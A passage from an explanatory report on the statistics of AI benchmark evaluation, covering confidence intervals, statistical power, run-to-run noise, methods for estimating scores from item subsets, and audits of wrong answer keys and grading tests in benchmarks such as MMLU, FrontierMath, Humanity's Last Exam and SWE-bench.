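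The researchers also simulated items in clusters, with each cluster's accuracy varying around the system's overall accuracy. On small tests, intervals based on the simple standard error and on the clustered one that Miller recommends both fell short of their stated coverage. Only a Bayesian method that models the clusters reached it at every test size. The clustered formula estimates the variation between clusters from the data, and a small test has few clusters.

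When two systems were tested on the same items, every method except the Bayesian ones fell well short of nominal coverage on the smallest tests. The paired textbook interval did about as well as the Bayesian one when the systems were equally accurate, but worse than it as the true difference in accuracy grew. For systems tested on separate items, Fisher's exact test can give an interval for the odds ratio (one system's odds of success divided by the other's). This interval guarantees coverage but is often uninformative. It was infinitely wide in 43.5% of tests with three items and 6.5% of tests with 30.

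Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Wilson or Bayesian interval for a single score, and Bayesian methods for comparisons, clusters and scores that are not simple averages. The slowest of their Bayesian calculations took 200 milliseconds. Unlike confidence intervals, Bayesian methods also give the probability that one system is better than another. If one system gets 24 of 30 items right and another gets 21 right out of a different 30, the probability that the first is better is about 80%, assuming every accuracy was equally plausible beforehand.

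### When the choice of formula matters

Miller recommends the standard formulas for tests with "a large number of questions" and advises builders of new tests to write at least 1,000. Bowyer and colleagues agree that these formulas work for thousands of items but disagree about smaller tests. On smaller tests, how well the formulas work depends on the system's accuracy as well as the number of items. The table gives the calculated coverage of nominal 95% intervals for independent items.

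| Items | True accuracy | Textbook interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 96% | 96% |
| 30 | 80% | 95% | 96% |
| 30 | 95% | 78% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 94% | 94% |
| 100 | 80% | 93% | 94% |
| 100 | 95% | 88% | 97% |
| 1,000 | 50% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 94% | 95% |

The textbook interval is adequate even with 30 items for a system near 50% accuracy, but for one near 95% it misses the true accuracy more than one time in five with 30 items and about one time in eight with 100. At 99% accuracy, even with 1,000 items, the interval contains the true accuracy only about 93% of the time. The formula needs a reasonable number of both successes and failures, and a system that is right 95% of the time makes only five mistakes in 100 items on average. The choice of formula therefore matters most for strong systems on nearly solved tests and for safety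 tests in which failures are rare.

Bowyer and colleagues decline to name a size at which the textbook formula becomes safe, because it varies from case to case. They argue that evaluators lose nothing by using the better methods everywhere. On tests of moderate size, the textbook formula often gives a similar interval. For example, if a system solves 137 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, the textbook interval is 77.9% to 89.2% and the Wilson interval is 77.1% to 88.4%.

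Ignoring clusters can cause far larger errors. The reading test DROP has thousands of questions, but its simple standard error was only a third of Miller's clustered one. A 95% interval based on the simple error would therefore contain the true score only about 48% of the time.

### Underpowered experiments and inflated gains

Simulation can also estimate statistical power. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) applied it to research on natural language processing. The researcher assumes a true difference between two systems, simulates many test sets from it and runs a significance test on each. The estimated power is the share of test sets that give a significant result in the right direction.

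"With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility" opens with an example in which 65% of all people prefer one dialogue system to another. A study of 100 people has a more than 80% chance of detecting a significant preference, while a study of 25 people has only about a 30% chance. The smaller study's significant results also exaggerate the preference, because at least 18 of the 25 people must prefer the better system for the result to be significant. Average support for that system across these significant results is 76%. With 100 people, the average is about 66%, close to the true 65%. If researchers publish only significant results, a literature of small studies will make improvements look larger than they are.

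Card and colleagues then examined GLUE, at the time a leading collection of language-understanding tests. For its three smallest test sets, the average improvement in papers that claimed a new record was below the smallest difference the set could reliably detect. On WNLI (147 items), the average improvement was 1.7 points and the smallest detectable difference was 5.3. The average improvement was 0.6 points on both MRPC (1,725 items) and SST-2 (1,821 items), where the smallest detectable differences were 1.6 and 1.0. The best systems already scored 92% on MRPC and 97% on SST-2, so the remaining improvements were too small to detect reliably even with more than 1,700 items.

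Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, so the researchers estimated what such tests would have found. They predicted that 46% of the claimed improvements came from comparisons with adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant. These predictions come from trends across 14 papers, so they are more reliable for the field as a whole than for any single result. In machine translation, a typical test of 2,000 sentences had about 75% power to detect a one-point difference in BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations.

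### Run-to-run noise on contest mathematics

The AIME 2024 benchmark has 30 problems, so each right answer adds 3.3 points to the score. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models on it 20 times each. They changed only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, and the same model's score varied by as much as 15 points. They report 5 to 15 points as a standard deviation, but independent answers to 30 questions can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. The larger figure makes more sense as the difference between the highest and lowest runs.

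The researchers recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Averaging them reduces the error from random variation between runs, but not the uncertainty from using a sample of only 30 contest problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averaged 28.7% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points between runs. Averaging ten runs lowers the error from this variation to 1.5 points, but the margin of error for the model's accuracy on new problems falls only from about 16 points with one run to 13.5 with ten.

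Microsoft's *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) tests models on AIME contests from 1983 to 2025, with five runs each. Most models did substantially worse on the 1994 and 2025 problems. The report also warns that two sets of five runs on the same 30 problems can lead to different conclusions.

Ten runs were enough to overturn some published claims of improvement on these problems. Several groups had trained the small DeepSeek model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. One group reported that its Open-RS models gained 10 to 15 points on several mathematics tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the three Open-RS models on AIME 2024 and found average scores of 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, none significantly better than the original model's 28.7%. Another model, DeepScaleR, did improve on the original, scoring 37.0% on the 2024 problems and still leading by eight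 points on the 2025 problems.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also conclude that reinforcement learning tends to overfit to the older contest, since several models gained less on the 2025 problems. The evidence is weak for some of these models. FastCuRL's gain fell from 7.6 points to 4.7, but run-to-run noise alone gives that 2.9-point drop a standard error of about 2.9 points. The evidence is stronger for LIMR and Oat-Zero, both trained from Qwen2.5 Math 7B, whose gains of 10.0 and 7.3 points disappeared on the new contest. Run-to-run noise can't explain that, though the two contests may also differ in difficulty.

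The same model's average score on AIME 2024 varied by 6 to 8 points across five computer clusters. With ten runs on each cluster, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about four points between the best and worst clusters, so the hardware or its software probably contributed.

Training also adds random variation that more test items cannot remove. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, found that retraining a 35-billion-parameter model with a different seed changed its accuracy by more than any of the improvements being tested. Detecting the largest improvement, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs for each version, and detecting an improvement of 3.2 points would take about 40. Both run counts are rough because the study measured this variation with only three seeds.

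Some tests give much steadier results. *DERELAB* (2026) generates its reasoning problems by program, and it tested eight models on 20 fresh sets of problems. About 95% of the variation in scores reflected consistent differences between models and between types of problem, and only 5% came from the particular set used. The 95% figure depends on which models took part, though, because eight models of very different ability would produce a high figure even if the test could not distinguish two similar ones.

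### Noise from items and noise from runs

When two models take the same test, the comparison contains noise from the choice of questions and from chance differences between runs. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Wang collected about 1,000 runs per question. In comparisons between models, the standard error from the choice of questions was typically less than half of that from chance variation in a single run. The balance depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about programs, runs contributed more noise at a temperature of 0.8 and questions contributed more at 0.2, but the total hardly changed.

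When most of the noise comes from variation between runs, averaging can reveal differences that are hard to detect in a single run. Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two versions of a model during training. With one answer per task, the better version led by 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging over five consecutive stages of training raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

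A researcher might estimate the noise in a test's scores by running the test five times and calculating the spread of the five overall scores. In Wang's simulation with 100 questions, the typical error of this estimate was about 22 times that of an estimate based on question-by-question results, which uses 500 individual results instead of five overall scores.

Few runs per question can also inflate estimates of the noise from items. Wang treated the 1,000 real runs on MATH500 as the truth, drew five for each question, and estimated how much the gap between two models varied from question to question. Without a correction for the small number of runs, the estimate was off by about 70%, even when the simulated test had 2,000 questions. Random variation in five runs makes two models look different on questions that are equally hard for both, and adding questions does not correct this because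 the new ones have the same error.

A higher average score doesn't always make a model more useful. In one of Wang's examples, one model has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and another has a 90% chance. If both answer each question many times and submit their most common answer, both get every question right. Enough repeated runs would show a significant 30-point gap, but a user who can run the extra attempts would see no difference.

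### Estimating a score from fewer items

A full benchmark can take many hours to run, so several groups have tried to estimate the score from part of it. The best-known method, tinyBenchmarks (2024), starts with the item-by-item results of 395 earlier models. It uses these results to fit a statistical model of how items and AI models interact, groups similar items and keeps 100 representative ones (Das, Patwari and colleagues, *MINCE*, 2026). A new AI model answers only those 100 items, and the statistical model predicts its full score.

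The prediction depends on new models finding the same items hard as earlier models did. If all the earlier models failed at long arithmetic, their results contain little information about which arithmetic items are harder, and the method may underrate a new model that has mastered the skill. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt found in 2025 that such predictions are less accurate for models unlike those used to choose the items. Wang adds that a few questions can't give a reliable signal when results vary widely from run to run.

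*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) considers an even harder case, in which the model has answered no items from the benchmark. The prediction must rely on the model's results on other tasks and other models' results on the benchmark. Those results may not reveal an unusual weakness that the model has on the benchmark.

Das and colleagues use a simpler method, MINCE, which keeps a random subset of the benchmark and optimizes only its size. For each candidate size, MINCE draws 10,000 random subsets from a benchmark that seven models have already completed. For each subset, it records the largest gap between subset score and full score among the seven models, then finds the value that 95% of these gaps stay below. It stops adding items when the next step would lower that value by less than one point. The chosen subset then stays fixed for all later models.

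| Benchmark | All items | Items kept | Largest gap, the seven original models | Largest gap, new models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 541 | 250 | 1.8 points | 8.2 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 400 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 1,500 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 1,500 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The new models included larger ones and ones stored at lower numerical precision. Their gaps on GSM8K, MMLU and MMLU-Pro were about what the formula for a random sample predicts. For GSM8K, the formula predicts an average gap of about 1.6 points at 65% accuracy, and four of the new models averaged 1.55 points.

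The 8.2-point gap on IFEval came from a version of Phi-4-mini that scored 62.4% on the full benchmark and 54.2% on the subset. The standard error from drawing the subset is only about two points, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Das and colleagues attribute it to low precision combined with this type of task, and advise keeping more items when a decision depends on the score.

MINCE has no formal guarantee for new models. Its stopping rule also depends on how many items each step adds, since smaller steps bring smaller improvements and end the search sooner. Das and colleagues report that its average error is 12 times lower than tinyBenchmarks' on MMLU and 3.3 times lower on GSM8K. Part of that advantage comes from test size, because MINCE keeps 1,500 items on MMLU and 400 on GSM8K, while tinyBenchmarks keeps 100 on each. With random samples, the extra items alone would reduce the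 error by factors of about 4 on MMLU and 2.3 on GSM8K.

A method from Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, does come with a guarantee. It uses earlier models' results to predict the new model's chance of success on every question in the benchmark, and updates the predictions after each answer. It tends to choose questions whose outcome is uncertain or would teach it most about the model. Choosing questions this way would normally bias the score, so the estimate includes a correction:

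estimate = average prediction for all N questions + average of (result − prediction) / (N × q)

The second average covers the questions the model has answered. Each result is 1 or 0, and q is the probability that the method chose that question. If all questions are equally likely to be chosen, N × q is 1. A question twice as likely to be chosen counts half as much, which cancels the effect of choosing it more often. If the predictions average 70% and the results are five points below them on average, the estimate is 65%.

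This estimate is right on average for any model, even one unlike all earlier models. If the predictions are poor, the interval widens, but it should still contain the model's score on the full benchmark at about the stated rate. In tests on two collections of benchmarks, the method matched the precision of random selection with as few as a fifth of the questions.

The interval's guarantee holds only approximately, and only when the number of questions asked is large, because it relies on a version of the central limit theorem. Wu and colleagues calculate that a simple interval with a strict guarantee would have a margin of 157 percentage points after 1,200 questions, which is too wide to be useful. The interval estimates the score on the existing benchmark, with one fixed result per question, so even a narrow interval leaves out run-to-run noise and uncertainty about new questions.

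### Wrong answer keys in simulation and resampling

These experiments all assume the marking is correct. A simulation has no answer key, because the program generates each answer as right or wrong. An interval with 95% coverage in a simulation can therefore miss the true accuracy far more often on a real test with errors in its answer key.

Resampling experiments treat the score on the full benchmark as the truth, even if the answer key contains mistakes. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, and a system answers 95% of all items correctly but never happens to match a wrong key. Its full score is about 90%. A random subset will usually give a score near 90% too, so a method such as MINCE would record only a small gap. The interval from Wu and colleagues would also settle around 90%, five points below the true accuracy.

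Repeated runs can't reveal an error in the answer key either. If a model gives the right answer to a wrongly keyed question in all ten runs, it scores zero every time, which looks like a consistent failure.

If item-by-item results show that strong models fail a question more often than weak ones, its answer key may be wrong. Wang mentions a filter that finds such questions, but warns that run-to-run noise makes it hard to tell whether any particular one is faulty. Someone still has to work out the answer again and compare it with the key.

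## Audits of answer keys in question-and-answer benchmarks

To audit a benchmark is to work out its answers again and compare them with the key.

### How an audit works

Auditors can check every item, a random sample, or only the items that look suspicious. In a careful audit, an expert solves each item before seeing the listed answer. If the two answers differ, another expert decides whether the error is in the key, the first expert's answer or the wording of the question.

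Auditing a random sample of items gives an estimate of the whole benchmark's error rate, with a margin of error. If auditors find five errors in 100 items, the Wilson interval for the error rate is about 2% to 11%, so a system that answers every question correctly could score anywhere from 89% to 98%. Estimating a 5% error rate to within two percentage points takes about 460 items. If auditors find no errors in 100 items, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

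Auditors also make mistakes, which the interval doesn't account for. Suppose 5% of the keys are wrong, and an auditor catches 80% of those but objects to 2% of the correct ones. The auditor will dispute 5.9% of all items, and about a third of those disputes will be mistaken.

Auditors can save work by checking only suspicious items, such as those where a strong model's answer differs from the key. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 50 of them with wrong keys. A strong model answers 90% of the items correctly, whether or not the key is right, and never matches a wrong key. It is marked wrong on 145 items: the 50 with wrong keys and 95 that it answered incorrectly. Checking those 145 finds all 50 wrong keys with about a seventh of the effort of checking every item. But about a third of the checked items have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the whole benchmark, so the error rate found in the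 audit applies only to the items checked.

A real model will also match some wrong keys, which auditors will miss if they check only its failures. They can estimate how many by also checking a random sample of the items that the model passed. If they check 100 of the 855 passes and find no wrong keys, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 26 wrong keys among the passes.

### From ImageNet to MMLU

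In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) audited ten widely used image, text and audio test sets. Their algorithm flagged items whose listed label was given a low probability by a trained classifier. Crowd workers then reviewed the flagged items and confirmed 51% of the flags on average. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across the ten sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet's validation set.

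They also found that wrong labels can favour larger models. Larger models often scored better on the original labels, but smaller models often did better on the mislabelled items once these were corrected. This is probably because the larger models had learned to reproduce the labellers' mistakes. Which of two models ranks higher can therefore depend on how common mislabelled items are. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the small classifier ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by six percentage points.

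Students gathered MMLU's exam questions, which cover 57 subjects, by hand from free online sources. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) describes MMLU-Redux, a recheck of 5,700 of the roughly 14,000 questions, and estimates an error rate of 6.49%. Some errors were simple copying mistakes, such as a question whose answer is B in the source but C in MMLU. Others were harder to classify, such as questions too unclear to have one right answer.

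The errors were spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the questions the auditors analysed had errors. An error rate of 6.49% is tolerable for a rough overall MMLU score, but a virology score from the same benchmark is close to worthless.

Vendrow and colleagues (2025) published re-checked versions of 15 benchmarks, which they called "platinum" benchmarks. They aimed to remove wrong answers in the keys and ambiguous questions, so that any remaining failure would be a model error.

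A benchmark with corrected questions and answers can still produce wrong scores if the grader makes mistakes. Omni-MATH-2 is a cleaned version of a set of 4,428 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with 647 problems edited and 247 tagged as unsuitable for grading against an exact answer. When two model graders scored five models on the remaining 4,181 problems, the choice of grader changed both the scores and the ranking. People examined a sample of the graders' disagreements on clean questions and found that the original grader, Omni-Judge, was wrong in 96.4% of them.

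### FrontierMath

Careful writing and review do not guarantee a low error rate. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, and a typical one takes a researcher in the field several hours to solve. Epoch AI, the research group that developed the benchmark, had other mathematicians review every problem for correctness and ambiguity. When it then commissioned second reviews of a random subsample, about one in 20 of those problems needed correction.

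Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) gave an estimated error rate of 7% for FrontierMath at release. Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, but used an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

Errors began to surface in January 2026 in Tier 4, the 50 hardest problems, of which Epoch keeps 48 private for scoring. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one problem had a faulty grader and another had a faulty problem statement. Five OpenAI models had solved the first without getting credit. Epoch reran the stronger models on the corrected version of the second, and two of the same five solved it. Each of the 48 problems is worth 2.1 percentage points, so two faulty problems could lower a model's score by more than four points.

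On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed most of the flags were valid and promised new scores after a full human review. It released version 2 on 12 June. The counts below come from its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in version 1 | 300 | 50 | 350 |
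| Corrected | 123 | 12 | 135 |
| Removed | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Share with errors | 43% | 38% | 42% |
| Problems in version 2 | 295 | 43 | 338 |

An unlucky subsample can't explain the gap between one in 20 and 42%. If 42% of the problems were faulty, even a random sample of 20 would contain at most one error only about three times in 10,000. The second reviewers must have missed most of the errors, catching about one in eight if the two figures count the same kinds of error. One possible reason is that a reviewer who reads the author's solution, rather than spending hours or days solving the problem afresh, can easily make the same mistake.

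The corrections could change Tier 4 scores a great deal. Suppose a model solved ten of the original 50 problems, none of them faulty, and also solves half of the 12 corrected ones. Its score rises from 20% to 37% (16 of 43) with no change in ability. A model that solved the same ten but none of the corrected problems rises only to 23%, so two models tied in version 1 can end up 14 points apart. Even without key errors, chance made the old scores very uncertain. Gemini 3 Pro's 19% on Tier 4 had a standard error of 6 points.

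The errors also undermine an earlier estimate of how many problems were beyond AI. In October 2025, Epoch collected every run it had on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and found that models had solved 165 of them, or 57%, at least once. It estimated that even unlimited further runs would reach no more than 70%. Subtracting 10% for faulty problems from the remaining 30% left 20% that were probably out of reach for the models of the time. But 43% of the problems in those tiers turned out to have errors, so only 57% were sound. If the models had failed all the faulty problems, they would already have solved nearly every sound one. The share of sound problems they solved is probably lower than that, because a model can get the listed answer to a flawed problem. On one public problem with a mistake in its statement, several models had been giving the right answer to the question as written.

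Epoch has made only 12 of the problems public. Secrecy keeps the answers out of training data, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors. One alternative is to use problems that need no answer key. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* introduces a benchmark of 68 problems that were open in August 2026. The proof checker Lean checks whether a system has proved or disproved each one, so auditors only have to confirm that each formal statement matches the intended problem.

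### Humanity's Last Exam and tests built from failures

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-written questions in many subjects, whose makers accepted a question only if leading AI models had failed it. In July 2025, the non-profit research laboratory FutureHouse checked the text-only chemistry and biology questions with a literature-searching AI agent and human experts. It estimated that 29% (± 3.7 points) of the answers conflicted with published research. The makers also reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and estimated an expert disagreement rate of about 18%.

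The two estimates measure slightly different things, and neither is exactly the share of wrong keys, because a published paper can be wrong and an expert can disagree with a correct answer. Both are high enough to affect how scores should be interpreted. A system that answers 90% of such questions correctly and never matches a wrong key would score 74% if 18% of the keys were wrong, and 64% if 29% were.

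Keeping only the questions that models fail is likely to raise the share with wrong answer keys, because a correct answer is marked as a failure when the key is wrong. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 3% of them with wrong keys, and the models fail all 30 of those but only 10% of the other 970. The test then keeps 127 questions, and 24% of them have wrong keys.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, whose labels other researchers had already checked twice. Guo applied several selection rules and counted the wrong labels among the images that remained:

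| Images kept | Share of all images | Share with wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 11.1% |
| Those that one standard classifier gets wrong | about 25% | 28% |
| Those that four models all get wrong | 10.8% | 41.4% |
| Those that 66 classifiers all get wrong | 3.8% | 61% |

Only 11% of the images in the last row were correctly labelled, showed a single object, and contained nothing that any classifier named. These are the images that someone building a hard test would want.

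The effect is avoidable. ImageNet-A is also a set of images that a classifier got wrong, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects. Guo found wrong labels in about 10% of a sample (interval 5% to 16%), which is no worse than ordinary ImageNet. However, this kind of check takes seconds for a picture and may take an expert hours for a research question in chemistry.

### Model agreement as an error detector

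Strong models now answer most exam questions correctly, so when they disagree with an answer key, the key may be wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder tested this in December 2026 with 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), all 12 models gave the same answer, which contradicted the key, on 69 questions. The key was wrong for all 63 that the researchers could resolve, and the models' answer was right for 61 of those.

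One of the questions asks how importing a Chinese-made entertainment system affects US net exports and GDP. According to the answer key, both fall. All 12 models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, because the purchase adds as much to consumption as it subtracts from net exports.

Even if all six unresolved keys were right, 91% of the flags would be genuine. But the signal missed most of the known errors. MMLU-Redux had already corrected 85 wrong keys in this set, and the 12 models unanimously opposed only 34 of them, a detection rate of 40% (Wilson interval 30% to 51%). If the signal detects unknown errors at the same rate, the 63 confirmed errors imply about 157 wrong keys in all, or 2.9% of the questions. The true number could well be higher, because earlier auditors probably found the more obvious errors.

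Guo's results for images show the same weakness. Of the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, 61% had wrong labels, but those mislabeled images accounted for only about a fifth of the wrong labels in the set.

Requiring unanimity wastes information, because a question that strong models fail and weak ones pass is also suspicious. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern on seven benchmarks and 114 models. Item response theory, developed for human exams, models the chance that a system of ability θ gives the listed answer:

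P = c + (d − c) / ( 1 + e^(−a(θ − b)) )

Here b is the item's difficulty, a is how sharply the item separates strong systems from weak ones, c is the chance that a very weak system matches the key, and d is the chance that an extremely strong one does. For a good item, d is close to 1. Land and Bikel fit the curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. They flag the item if the second curve fits better, which means that stronger systems are less likely to match the key.

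Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys. A much simpler method, which counts how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the key, reached 91.5%. The same count across all models, weighted equally, reached only 73.5%, so most of the useful evidence came from the strong models. These figures rely on another model, GPT-5.4, to judge which keys were wrong, and Land and Bikel call its labels "weak".

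The method flagged 874 of 19,164 items, and 81% of those had wrong keys or no single defensible answer, as did 3% of the unflagged items. Since 18,290 items were unflagged, that 3% amounts to about 550 faulty items, compared with about 710 among those flagged. Auditors who checked only the flagged items would therefore miss more than a third of the faulty ones.

Land and Bikel traced the errors to a few causes by manual inspection. Some benchmark builders label answers by a mechanical rule. One preferred answer on business etiquette in Japan says that women are expected to take the lead in meetings. Builders copied other errors from older benchmarks without checking them. Some items have no best answer, such as a geometry problem where the "right" and "wrong" responses both give the correct angle of 37 degrees and differ only in layout.

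*Fantastic Bugs*, a project by Sang Truong, Sanmi Koyejo and colleagues at Stanford, uses statistics to flag questions with unusual patterns of failure. A language model then explains what might be wrong with each flagged question before a person decides. Stanford AI Lab reports that up to 84% of the flagged questions were faulty, on nine benchmarks. Some of the faults were in the grading. For example, a grader that accepts only "4" would give no credit for "$4.00".

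### Checking a test with the systems it measures

Agreement between models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) examined three fairly small models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When the key marked two of the models wrong on the same question, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% after the researchers shuffled the answers between questions. Some of these shared "errors" must be right answers to questions with wrong keys, but the researchers also cite earlier work showing that models from different companies make related mistakes.

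Adding models therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent. If the correlation between any two models' errors were 0.5, 12 models would count as about two independent ones under the design-effect formula.

On 134 of the MMStar questions, all the models whose answers the software could read chose the same option, which differed from the answer key. Degtiarev and colleagues call these questions candidates for human review rather than errors. An earlier version of their software sometimes filled in a model's answer from the key. Fixing that bug increased the number of unanimous disagreements with the key elevenfold.

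The value of agreement also depends on how hard the questions are. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports tests that required eight candidate answers to each medical question to agree. On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, all eight agreed on 59% of questions, and 13.4% of those shared answers were wrong by the key. On the much harder MedXpertQA, they agreed on 29%, and 79% of the shared answers were wrong by the key. Flagging every shared answer that differs from the key would therefore flag 23% of all MedXpertQA questions. Even if 10% of the keys were wrong and the candidates caught every one, more than half of the flags would be false. Yue and Vance's near-perfect result came from 12 leading models on questions that such models find easy, so it does not apply to research-level tests.

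In *Unanimously Wrong*, an instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 shared answers. When the model was given retrieved evidence against its answer, it abandoned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong shared answers, but only 3.3% to 5.5% of the right ones. It still kept most of the wrong answers, so a model keeping its answer isn't proof that the answer key is wrong.

An audit can also bias the scores if the auditing model takes the test. Suppose a model disputes 100 keys in a 1,000-item benchmark and is right about 80 of them. If the benchmark's owner adopts all 100 of its answers, the model gets credit for 20 wrong answers, which adds two percentage points to its score. Another equally accurate model that answered those 20 items correctly loses two points, so the two models end up four points apart.

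A model may also agree with wrong keys because of how it was trained. Land and Bikel found that one reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers) matched 78% of the wrong keys they detected, compared with 38% for similar models. They suggest that its developers trained it on data that overlapped with the benchmarks or tuned it to them. An audit that relied on this model would miss many of the errors.

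These risks are manageable if models choose what to check and people or independent sources decide the answer. Epoch did this with FrontierMath. The AI-assisted review flagged a third of the problems, and people reviewed problems before Epoch released the corrected version. In October 2026, Epoch also began to publish reviews of benchmark quality more widely, as Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*.

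### When rankings survive correction

Wrong keys that no system's answers match don't affect the ranking, because removing those questions raises every score without changing the order. People often argue more broadly that all wrong keys hurt every system alike and so leave the ranking unchanged.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) tested 14 models on 3,076 medical questions from four benchmarks, including MedQA. They flagged a question as possibly having a wrong answer key if all 12 of their main models missed it and at least eight gave the same answer. Dropping the flagged questions can't change how the 12 models rank, even if every one of those keys is wrong, because none of the 12 got credit for them.

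In Yue and Vance's audit, all 12 models lost a mark on each of the 69 flagged questions, so removing those questions cannot change the models' ranking. Using the models' shared answers as the new keys would not change it either. The wrong keys that can affect a ranking are those that some models match and others don't, and an audit that searches for questions on which all models give the same answer misses them. A stable ranking after such an audit is therefore no evidence that the remaining errors are harmless.

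Other corrections have changed models' rankings, sometimes substantially. In Guo's audit of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that a model repeatedly failed, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label among the accepted answers. Rescoring against corrected labels changed the best model's accuracy by only 1.0 point but moved models in the top ten by up to two places. In work by Truong and Koyejo's group, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after revision (Stanford University, 2025).

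Wrong keys can also hide a large difference between strong systems. On the original GSM8K, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B each made 45 recorded errors. On the platinum version, Claude made two and Llama 17. McNemar's test gives p < 0.001 for that difference, whether or not the two models' errors overlap. The original test had enough questions to detect the difference, but faulty questions and answers obscured it.

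An uncorrected answer key is usually good enough for comparing systems whose scores are far apart. Nananukul and Kejriwal found that smaller models trailed larger ones from the same developers by 8.7 points on average, and key errors that affect both groups equally would barely change that gap. Errors matter more when the scores are close. On MedBullets, a set of 303 clinical cases, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 89.1% and Qwen 3.7 Plus 87.8%, a difference of four questions. If 4% of the answers in the key were wrong, correcting those 12 could erase or reverse the lead. The lead isn't statistically significant even if the key is correct.

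Correcting an answer key can change which models meet a fixed standard even if their ranking stays the same. Nananukul and Kejriwal report that only two of the six smaller models reach the human-expert score on MedQA. A correction that raised every score could bring another model up to that level. A fair comparison would also rescore the human experts with the corrected key, since they too lost marks for right answers.

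Claims about a system's remaining weaknesses need the most careful checking. The best models in the study scored 94.7% on MedQA, missing about 67 of its 1,273 questions. If 4% of the keys were wrong, about 51 of the answers marked wrong could be right. A hospital that wanted to know which cases such a model gets wrong would first have to check the key for all 67.

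## Audits of the automatic tests that grade coding and agent tasks

Coding and agent benchmarks usually grade with automatic tests instead of an answer key, so an audit has to examine the tests.

### How the grading works

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task starts from an issue, which is a user's report of a bug or a missing feature. An AI agent gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to that code.

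OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that two groups of hidden tests grade the agent's patch. Tests in the first group fail on the old code and pass once the developers' own fix is applied. Tests in the second group pass both before and after that fix, so they catch patches that break something else. The agent solves the task only if every test in both groups passes.

In other agent tasks, the agent must change something in its environment, such as a flight booking. The grader usually compares the final state of the environment, for example an airline's database, with the expected state.

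Each task counts as one item, however many tests it has. Extra tests can make the grade for that item more reliable, but they don't increase the sample size.

A person or a program chose what each automatic test checks, so its verdict can be wrong even though no human opinion is involved at the time of grading. Tests can accept an incomplete solution if no test exercises the missing part, and they can reject a correct one if it differs from the reference solution in a way that shouldn't matter. SWE-bench is prone to both errors because developers wrote its tests to confirm one particular fix, not to judge other people's solutions.

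### More tests for the same problems

*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration that a benchmark's tests can accept incorrect programs. It used a system called EvalPlus to add tests to HumanEval. One HumanEval problem is to return the elements that two lists share, in sorted order. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a set, a data type that doesn't preserve order. The program passed all the original tests but failed a new one in which both lists contained 6, 8 and 1.

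The researchers raised the average number of tests per problem from about 10 to 764. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, so 20 of the 145 programs originally marked correct were wrong. Two open models also overtook ChatGPT, but their leads of two and six problems out of 164 are too small to be reliable.

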